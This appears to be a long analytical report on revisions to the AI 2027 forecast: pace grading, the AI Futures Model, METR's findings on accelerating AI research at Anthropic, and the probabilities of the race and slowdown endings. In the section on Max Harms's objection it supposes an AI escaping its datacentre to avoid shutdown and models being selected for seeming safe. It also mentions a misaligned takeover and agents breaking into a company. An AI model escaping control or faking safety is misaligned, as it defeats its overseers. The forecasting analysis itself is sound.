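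Better data on uplift would help most, but there isn't much. The February grading could draw on METR's trial, which used early-2025 tools and open-source projects, and on a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate of a twofold speedup in coding. Faster coding does not speed up research by the same factor, because researchers still wait for compute to run their experiments.

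People can also agree on all the scores but disagree about dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but human-level AI to be far off, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. Pace multipliers built on benchmarks can't settle that disagreement.

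### The August 2026 grading

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%, depending on the measures and the kind of average used. Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. Under the AI Futures Project's formula, the same division as before, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

Some of the rise may come from changes in the grading. The later grading leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, which would push the average up. It also leaves out compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly done well, and grades uplift from public and internal models separately. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current speed of AI progress, but it means readers can't use the difference between 65% and 75% to measure how much that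 progress sped up.

The largest error in August was in public salience, which the authors had tied to a survey of how much people care about AI. The survey showed no progress, but Lifland and colleagues thought AI had become much more salient and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. A commenter replied that the survey deserved more trust than the impressions of people who spend their time among others interested in AI. One of the authors agreed that people with no other information should trust the survey more. He also relayed a better objection, that public attention does not change how fast AI advances, so the category has no place in a forecast of dates. Leaving it out would have raised the estimated pace and made the forecast dates earlier.

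Events had also begun to diverge from the scenario's plot. The authors thought the chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate. In the chapter on mid-2026, China's leadership recognizes the importance of AI and pools the country's research, but as far as the authors could tell, this had not happened. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as the fictional OpenBrain is by then. Neither miss changes the pace of AI research much, but both concern the theft and the rivalry that lead to the story's final vote.

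Kokotajlo was struck that the rescaled date came close to those from his other methods, but he barely changed his forecast because of it. He moved his model's dates for the Automated Coder one month earlier to account for the 75% result.

### Whether the pace can be constant

Rescaling all the dates by one number assumes that reality will keep lagging the scenario by the same proportion. But progress in AI 2027 accelerates, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so the lag may not stay proportional.

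At 65% of the scenario's pace, events covered about six months of the story in the nine months to the end of 2025, which left them roughly three months behind. If the pace stays at 65%, the delay keeps growing and coding automation comes 11 months late. If events instead follow the same curve with a fixed three-month delay, coding automation comes in April 2027 and superintelligence a year later. The two readings fit the 2025 results equally well but differ by more than a year on superintelligence. The authors say uplift had the expected slope from a lower start, which is closer to a fixed delay.

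A multiplier counted from April 2025 is an average over the whole period, so it lags when progress speeds up. At 75%, events had covered a little over 12 months of the story by mid-August 2026. If the February and August figures are taken at face value, events covered about six and a half months of the story in the first seven and a half months of 2026, a pace of 87%. Applying that pace to the rest of the story up to coding automation gives June 2027 instead of August 2027. The change in grading methods makes the 87% unreliable, but the average can only have risen to 75% if the recent pace was above 75%.

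Stretching the takeoff itself has even less support. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the year from coding automation to superintelligence becomes 18 months. But all the grading so far covers a period in which humans did most of the research. How quickly AI improves once AI does the research depends on other things, such as how much experiments depend on scarce compute, and slow progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 is almost no evidence about those.

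The clearest evidence that the pace had changed came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, which includes most of the period graded in February. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution was a 1.7-fold acceleration, which the scenario does not reach until five months later. On the measure closest to the scenario's plot, AI progress had therefore moved from far behind the scenario to ahead of it in nine months.

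This comparison uses one measure at one company, so it can't simply replace the 75%. If the world were five months ahead of the scenario as a whole, it would be in the scenario's April 2027, when OpenBrain already has its superhuman coder. For their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends in research ability and automation and ran their model again. They don't list rescaling the scenario among their methods.

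Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have read too much into METR's result. He largely endorsed it at first, but now thinks extra compute for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, less of the acceleration comes from AI doing research, and the comparison with AI 2027 makes the scenario look more accurate than it is. He also argues that faster automation of AI research is no evidence that superintelligence will quickly follow, since AI may still lack data from other fields. A forecaster who accepts this could move the scenario's automated researchers to an earlier date without changing the date of superintelligence, which a single pace multiplier can't do.

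## Revising arrival dates with a quantitative model

Rescaling the scenario changes every date by the same factor. With a quantitative model, a forecaster can instead change one assumption, such as how much AI speeds up research, and see how far each milestone moves. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 with the first generation of these models, which drew heavy criticism. Every revision since December 2025 has used the second generation, the AI Futures Model.

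### The April 2025 models and titotal's critique

In their time-horizon model, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed how long a coding task a superhuman coder would have to complete, and calculated when AI would reach that length if the length it could handle kept doubling. In their gaps model, they started from the date when AI would do very well on a benchmark called RE-Bench, then added time to close the gaps between that performance and a superhuman coder's. In both models, they shortened the estimated time to account for AI speeding up research in the meantime.

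In June 2025, a blogger known as titotal published a long critique whose targets included a version of the time-horizon model in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 months, the third takes about four, and even infinitely many doublings take only 5/0.1 = 50 months. Getting from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a year requires 11 doublings, or about 34 months. If AI could manage only one-second tasks today, it would need almost 23 doublings, but would take only 11 months longer. With steady five-month doublings, the difference would be about five years.

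A forecast from this curve depends much more on the curve's shape than on what AI can do today, and titotal thought the authors had not justified the shape. One reason to expect a curve like this is that an AI that could handle tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But a forecaster can't infer from this when the doubling time will start to shrink, or by how much. Titotal also objected to the research speedup that the authors built into the models for the period before AI could fully automate coding.

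Lifland checked titotal's critique for errors before it came out. He had released a revised model on 8 June, which titotal thought answered some but not most of the objections. In the August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues conceded much of the point about the curve. They wrote that people disagree strongly about how much the time-horizon trend will speed up, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. Lifland was also glad that he hadn't trusted the old model. Its median arrival date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own was 2030, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

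### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model tracks capability through effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with a tenth of the training compute, its effective compute has grown tenfold without any new chips. The model converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the model put the current level at 161 points, rising by 15 a year.

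At each time step in a run of the model, the level of capability determines how much coding work AI can do. Coding labour, research taste and the compute available for experiments determine how fast the software improves. Better software and more training compute then raise effective compute, which raises capability for the next step.

A forecaster who expects less help from AI before the Automated Coder (AC) arrives will get a later arrival date from the same evidence about current AI. In an invented example, AC is 24 months away at the pace of human research, so each quarter of the work would take humans six months. AI doesn't speed up the first quarter, but it makes progress 1.25 times as fast in the second, 1.5 times as fast in the third and 1.75 times as fast in the fourth. The four quarters then take 6, 4.8, 4 and 3.4 months, or about 18 months in all.

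Nobody knows how much effective compute AC requires, so the model also needs an anchor, a measurable quantity that grows with effective compute and whose level at AC the forecaster is willing to guess. The first version of the model used the coding time horizon. If a forecaster thinks AC requires a time horizon of one year, the model extends the time-horizon trend to find the effective compute at which it reaches one year.

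The forecaster has to guess most of these quantities, so the computer runs the model many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges the forecaster chose. This method is called Monte Carlo simulation. If AC arrives by the end of 2028 in 40% of the runs, the model's probability for that date is 40%. The forecaster then adjusts the result by judgement. In August 2026, for example, Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the 2026 updates, got a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 from the model. He lowered it to 60% because he thought the model was too confident.

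### Later dates in December 2025, earlier dates in April 2026

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new model's first results put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model's, in significant part because the authors now expected less speedup in AI research before that point. Titotal had questioned the old model's assumption about this speedup. Much of the delay therefore came from changing the model rather than from disappointing progress in 2025.

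The authors' medians for AGI also became later, by two and a half to three and a half years. For AC, Kokotajlo's median was now late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Lifland's earlier median of 2030 was for the superhuman coder, a somewhat harder milestone, so comparing the two dates understates how much his estimate changed.

In April 2026 the forecasters moved their dates back towards the present. Kokotajlo's median for AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the changes partly to a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend, and to new models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, that had kept up with it. They had at first assumed that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but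 Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for AC from three years to one.

A simple extrapolation shows how much each change matters. It assumes that the time horizon is now one hour and doubles at a steady rate, and that a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Time horizon needed for AC | Doublings needed | Wait |
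| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 69 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 50 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 11.0 | 44 months |

The shorter doubling time brings AC forward by 19 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another 6. The larger change is also better supported, because METR's data bear directly on the doubling time. Nobody has measured what time horizon AC requires, and Kokotajlo lowered his figure because of how capable Opus 4.6 seemed. A model can be more useful than its measured time horizon suggests, which is evidence for a lower requirement, so using Opus 4.6 to support both changes isn't necessarily double counting. But it is hard to separate the judgement about the requirement from the one about the doubling time.

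The authors gave a little weight to repeated claims by researchers at AI companies that automated AI research was coming soon. They argued that if nobody at the companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must count slightly in its favour.

### Uplift and revenue as new anchors

By August 2026 the forecasters were less happy with the time horizon as an anchor. They were no longer sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to AC. They added two more anchors, coding uplift and the leading company's revenue, and each forecaster chose how to weight the three.

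The uplift method assumes that "uplift minus 1" grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so subtracting 1 leaves only the gain. In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or a doubling time of about two months.

Lifland and colleagues thought this was too fast, because the last survey followed Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. They recalculated as though the model had come out later, in line with the trend, which lengthened the seven months to more than twelve and the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and for Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who both thought uplift was growing more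 slowly.

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x and the uplift at AC at 20x. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at five months each. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The starting level is very uncertain, though. METR's trials had found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4x. With 20x still as the target, the date of AC depends on the starting level and the doubling time as follows:

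| Uplift in August 2026 | AC if the gain doubles every 5 months | AC if it doubles every 3.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2x | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2x | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The method's main weakness is that it relies on self-reports from staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) had judged that another Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Lifland and colleagues responded to the general concern about self-reports by arguing that a constant bias would not affect the doubling time. If staff always report three times the true gain, the true gain has still grown twelvefold. A constant bias would still distort the starting level, however, and the table shows that both the starting level and the growth rate matter.

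The revenue method is cruder. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. The authors extended a slower version of that trend to the revenue they expect a company to have when it reaches AC.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him more confident. Their agreement is some evidence for the date, but much weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because one person guessed the inputs for all three methods and each method uses the same model of compute growth and research. The authors acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before he chose his.

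The August medians for AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Since April, Kokotajlo's median had moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five. Their 80% ranges differed far more than their medians, with Kokotajlo's ending in April 2030 and Lifland's in October 2070. The forecasters also settled on forecasting when AI would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible. Some had already been assuming this, although their published explanations implied that they were allowing for a slowdown.

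### METR's report on Anthropic

Less than three months later, the forecasts moved again by much more, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it free use of their models.

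METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. In October 2025 the index's growth rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. METR estimates that the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Part of the acceleration shows up only in unreleased models. Mowshowitz pointed out that an earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7.

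The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's other estimates. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR's overall range, 1.3 to 3, is wider than the confidence interval.

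METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

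### The November forecast

A simple sum roughly reproduces the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI alone. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution is 0.72. The result depends heavily on both inputs:

| Overall pace | If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration | If AI accounts for 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
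| 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.45x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 2x |

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the fastest progress of the three authors', the August version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7x by November 2026. The authors responded by keeping only the runs in which AI's contribution in November matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027, three months after they published the update.

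They also tried several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Date of SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Model runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the research uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

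The filtered runs give the earliest date because they usually start with better research taste, equal to that of a median human researcher by September 2026, and because they allow progress to accelerate further. Adding a requirement of a 1.2x speedup in May 2026 moved the date later, because the typical filtered run had been accelerating faster than that.

After weighing these results, all the authors thought SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland changed his forecast even more, moving it at least two years earlier in under three months, since his August median for AC, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

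The authors tried to work out why the model had failed. They considered both wrong inputs and flaws in the model's structure, and one of their leading candidates was how it handles coding shortly before AC. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The cause of the failure affects how far the February date can be trusted, because the filter keeps the old model and its ranges of inputs. If the real acceleration came from something the model leaves out, the surviving runs reached 1.7x for the wrong reasons, and their later progress is a poor guide to real progress.

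### How far one estimate should move a forecast

Filtering on METR's report treats the 1.7x estimate as certain, so it gives a probability of 100% to the model's fast runs, in which AI has already sped up progress by 1.7x. Bayes's rule gives a smaller change because it allows for the estimate being wrong. The fast runs start with a probability of 4%, or odds of 4 to 96. If METR's report were five times as likely under the fast runs as under the slower ones, the odds would become 20 to 96, a probability of 17%.

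For the fast runs to reach even 50% probability, the report would have to be 24 times as likely under them as under the other runs. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it was, because METR relied mostly on evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen. A simulation could allow for this by keeping every run and weighting each by how likely METR would be to publish its estimate if that run were true. Slow runs would then count for less.

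But 4% is probably too low a starting point, because it assumes that the model is right. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident in the model and thinks the chance of such a speedup is 30% if the model is wrong. The prior is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 9%, and the same report raises it to 34%. The forecaster's confidence in the model should also fall from 80% to 68%. Some evidence for a speedup had also appeared between August and November. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already put the speedup at 1.5x or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

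Lifland and colleagues only partly allow for this problem. They present the 1.7x as conditional on METR being right, and they don't adopt February 2027 as their forecast. The straight-line extrapolation also gives a date in 2027 without any further acceleration, so their conclusion depends on the recent pace but not on the filter. Suppose, for illustration, that SAR is 30 ECI points away. Progress at 29 points a year would cover that distance in about 12 months. At 1.3 times the old rate, which METR would not have found surprising, it would take 18 months and SAR would arrive in 2028. The other methods also rely largely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement can't rule out this slower pace.

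In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a slightly more cautious forecast from the same evidence. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, but without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. That seems a reasonable allowance for the chance that METR's estimate is too high.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

If AI makes overall progress 1.7 or 2 times as fast, it must be speeding up researchers by far more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better software and more training compute, and AI has sped up only the software. To double overall progress, software has to improve three times as fast if it normally supplies half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two-thirds.

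Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making software progress two to three times as fast with no extra compute then requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times as much, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12x in October 2026, which is close to Cotra's figure.

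Tadepalli had used a similar calculation to support METR's conclusion but later came to distrust it. The 12x figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff chose an emoji to show how much faster the latest model made their own work. He tested a lower figure, 7x, by asking what Anthropic would give up to keep its AI. In Greenblatt's model of research, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so speeding up labour sevenfold is worth as much as multiplying experimental compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11. If the 7x figure were right, Anthropic should be willing to lose 91% of that compute, or 98% of its researchers, rather than lose its AI. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree.

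OpenAI asked its researchers a question like this. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3x, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster. Because GPT-5.2 is itself a capable assistant, the answers leave out what researchers had already gained from older models. Even so, 1.3x is hard to reconcile with 12x, and researchers are probably less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up.

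Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also attributes part of the acceleration to experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model, twice the usual amount of experimental compute would speed up overall progress by 1.24x with no help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly did expand its experimental compute, because more productive researchers can make use of more experiments. He estimates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. At an overall pace of 1.9x, AI's contribution would then be below 1.45x.

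This is a strong objection to the 1.7x figure and to the filtered runs, but a weaker one to the straight-line extrapolation, which assumes only that the recent pace will continue. That pace could continue for a while if Anthropic keeps adding experimental compute. It is also somewhat odd to separate the two causes, because if the company bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI is partly responsible for what the compute achieved. In practice, the two differ because software can improve without new chips, while additional experimental compute has to come from new datacentres or from other uses. A forecaster who accepts Tadepalli's account should expect less further acceleration.

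Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose recent Gemini models have caught up with much of the competition. If AI's help with research were decisive, a company that many observers thought had weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He admits that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

### Earlier dates and a likelier intelligence explosion

METR's report covers the automation of AI research, while the November forecast extends to TED-AI. In the AI Futures Model, progress from SAR to TED-AI comes from more AI research, so anything that makes SAR arrive earlier also makes TED-AI arrive earlier. But people who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually expect the delay to come between SAR and TED-AI, so Tadepalli thinks METR's evidence gives them little reason to change their minds.

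Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a related distinction between the claim that AI may soon automate AI research and the claim that progress may then keep accelerating all the way to superintelligence. He thinks the METR report is strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second. He divides the second into three stages. More capable AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase the total research effort even if compute is scarce, and the extra effort has to produce more capable AI.

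The report changed his view most on the first stage, because the labour supplied by AI seems to have grown much faster than he would have expected from the rise in ECI. On the second stage, it is evidence against the most extreme view of compute, that extra labour barely helps. He finds it more plausible that compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace, but a doubling is too small to show whether it does. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

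On the third stage, Davidson partly answers sceptics of AI's role. If progress did double and AI supplied little of the labour, the same research effort must be producing more progress than before. That also makes an intelligence explosion more likely, because each improvement yields more. He allows an exception if hiring or experimental compute grew much faster, which Tadepalli thinks happened.

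Davidson concludes that the evidence is inconclusive, and is less confident than the AI Futures Project. This difference has a large effect on the forecast for TED-AI. A forecaster who gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving early enough in 2027, and TED-AI a 50% chance of then following before the end of the year, gets 35% for TED-AI, the bottom of the authors' range. Lowering the second probability to 20% gives 14%. Davidson adds that AI progress would still become much faster once AI automates the research, even if it didn't keep accelerating after that.

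## Shifting weight between the race and slowdown endings

A forecaster can be sure when AI will automate research and still not know whether anyone will slow AI development, or whether slowing it would help. In AI 2027, a committee votes on whether to slow down, and humanity's survival depends on the result.

### Why the scenario has two endings

The AI 2027 team thought the race ending was more likely, so Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lifland why they had also written a slowdown ending. Lifland said they wanted to work out what success would look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. They found the attempt useful because it showed them how hard it was to make a longer slowdown believable. He said they also worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were, and they wanted to appeal to a wider range of readers.

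The second ending is therefore partly a presentation choice, and including two endings doesn't imply that they are about equally likely. Lifland said the authors disagreed on the probability of the slowdown going well, but he gave no figures.

### Four combinations of choice and outcome

Each ending pairs a choice (race or slow down) with an outcome (misaligned or aligned AI). The scenario doesn't depict the other two combinations.

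| | Misaligned AI takes over | AI ends up aligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading project races on | Race ending | Alignment proves easier than expected, or the company gets lucky |
| Leading project slows down | The slowdown is too short, or it collapses | Slowdown ending |

Some of the authors' colleagues take seriously the possibility that companies could race and still avoid a misaligned takeover. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, with Ryan Greenblatt as a new co-author. Greenblatt gives a 55% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover even if companies race at nearly full speed, while Kokotajlo gives 10%. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports both figures, which come from a comparison of policies that Lifland wrote to accompany the scenario.

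A slowdown can also make a later race more dangerous. Kokotajlo said on Lawfare's podcast that ten times as much compute might make AI research about three times as fast. If countries agreed to slow down and the agreement collapsed after the world's compute had grown a hundredfold, the new race would run about ten times as fast as the one they had stopped.

Aligned AI can still lead to a bad outcome, since it may obey only a few people, as it does in the slowdown ending. The introduction to AI 2040 describes AI 2027 as predicting "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls the two outcomes oligarchy and extinction. A forecaster who moves weight from the race ending to the slowdown ending is predicting fewer deaths, but not necessarily a future AI 2027's authors would welcome.

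### Max Harms's objection to the slowdown ending

Max Harms thinks the race ending is the only realistic one. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Harms writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The authors agree that humanity needs luck in that ending. Harms thinks it needs more luck than they do, for several reasons:

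- Agent-4 would have read AI 2027, or something like it, and would know that a committee might shut it down. It would escape from its datacentre as a precaution, whereas in the story it stays and gets caught.
- Political leaders are used to managing people, so they would respond to misalignment by asking for better oversight. They would probably not see a need to build a different kind of mind.
- If one country stopped and went back to weaker models, its rivals would overtake it. If the United States and China both paused, people who opposed the pause would take the models elsewhere, and both governments would probably cheat.
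- Researchers who choose between models by how safe they seem may end up choosing the ones that are best at seeming safe.
- American politics would have to stay calm through a presidential election in the middle of all this.

The first and last of these count mainly against the specific story in the text, because other slowdowns might start before an AI as capable as Agent-4 exists, or outside an election year. But rivals could overtake and governments could cheat in almost any slowdown, so those two problems should lower the probability of slowdowns in general. Harms was less firm about political leaders, and allowed that people with an engineering background, such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman, might influence them. Later events gave that exception some support. According to Hamamoto, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that the industry should deliberately slow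 down, and Musk replied that "Dario is right".

### The probabilities the authors have published

The fullest set of figures comes from AI 2040. The AI Futures Project presents its main storyline, Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction, but the accompanying comparison does contain predictions. Five of the authors estimated how likely the United States is to follow each of several plans. Lifland also estimated how each would turn out if the country attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto gives these numbers:

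| Plan | What happens | Chance that it happens (range across authors) | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover (Lifland) | Chance of a great future (Lifland) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and make AI research public | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
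| C+ | Domestic regulation buys at least two months | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C | The leading company gives up at least a month of its lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Another option, Plan S, halts frontier development altogether, and the authors count it under "other". Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates.

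All five forecasters thought Plan D, a near-full-speed race, was the most likely single path. Larsen gave it 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean 30%, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. The other four therefore gave the alternatives to a race a combined probability above 50%, while Larsen gave them exactly 50%.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the ending weights, because AI 2040 sends readers from Plan D to AI 2027's race ending and from Plan C to its slowdown ending. The weight of the race ending is the chance of Plan D multiplied by the chance of a takeover under it:

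- Kokotajlo: 30% × 90% = 27%
- Lifland: 25% × 75% = 19%
- Greenblatt: 28% × 45% = 13%

Multiplying Lifland's 40% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan C by the authors' 10–20% probability for the plan gives the slowdown ending a probability of 4–8%. Counting Plan C+ as well would roughly double that. On the narrow definition, Lifland's probabilities for the two endings add up to about a quarter, and the rest covers futures that AI 2027 doesn't describe. These figures are reconstructed from estimates made for another purpose, and they depend heavily on which plans count towards which ending.

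Rodriguez and Cox (2026) recorded a conversation with Kokotajlo on 27 and 28 July, and in their summary they report the authors' probability for Plan A "or something like it" as 5–20%. This is slightly higher than the 3–15% above, perhaps because it includes outcomes similar to Plan A. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. The authors' individual estimates of misaligned takeover under Plan A range from 19% to 30%, so he may not count every takeover as a total catastrophe. He also thought it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions.

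Kokotajlo has also given broader estimates. Hamamoto mentions an interview in which Kokotajlo put the chance of things going horribly wrong at 70%, and points out that this doesn't mean a 70% chance of extinction. Rodriguez reports that Kokotajlo gives a better future odds of roughly 25–30%. The two figures are consistent, but each combines the chance of a slowdown with the chance that it works, so neither can be used as the probability of a particular ending.

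Only one revision has been published. On 3 August 2026 Kevin Frazier, interviewing Kokotajlo for Lawfare, said that Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D from 30% to 20% since OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the numbers. If he still expected a takeover in 90% of races, the weight he gave to the race ending fell from 27% to 18% in less than a month. Hamamoto's article, which he last checked against the original at the end of October, still gives Kokotajlo's Plan D figure as 30%.

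The longest series of readings appears to be two from one summer. The regular updates are about dates. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues planned quarterly revisions of their "timelines and takeoff forecasts", and in August Lifland and colleagues said again that they intended to do this for timelines. Their November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. So the forecasts they revise most carefully are for a future they are trying to prevent, and they don't regularly publish the probability that they will prevent it.

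### The Swift Centre panel

A panel of outside forecasters has since estimated the missing probability. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned the panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel estimated how likely deliberate pacing, meaning any intentional slowing of AI development, was to delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. Its combined probability for a delay of at least 12 months was 19%, according to Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, published on 8 December 2026.

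A year is much longer than the slowdown in AI 2027, which lasts a few months. Oscar calculates that the panel's median delay was about four months and its mean about eight. By these figures, a delay as long as the one in the slowdown ending is about as likely as not. But the delay might come from many small measures rather than from a company stopping to replace a misaligned model. Some forecasters thought existing safety measures might already have caused a month of delay.

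Four forecasters gave a 25–30% chance that pacing required by the US government would cause a delay of at least one month, and four gave 55–70%. Those in the lower group tended to expect TED-AI sooner. Estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay ranged from 17% to 80%. Much of that range came from disagreement about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and about how likely the two countries were to reach a deal.

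They agreed more about what a long delay would require. One or two companies might slow down voluntarily, but getting all the companies near the frontier to do so would probably take government action, and a catastrophe caused by AI would make that more likely. State governments are more likely to try than the federal government, but less able to cause a major delay. Federal action needs the president's support or a two-thirds majority in both chambers of Congress.

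Oscar added the panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's November dates, which moved the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. That shift may be slightly too large. The November dates assume no more pacing than in the recent past, so they already include any delay from existing measures, and the panel's numbers may include the same delay.

### An illustrative total

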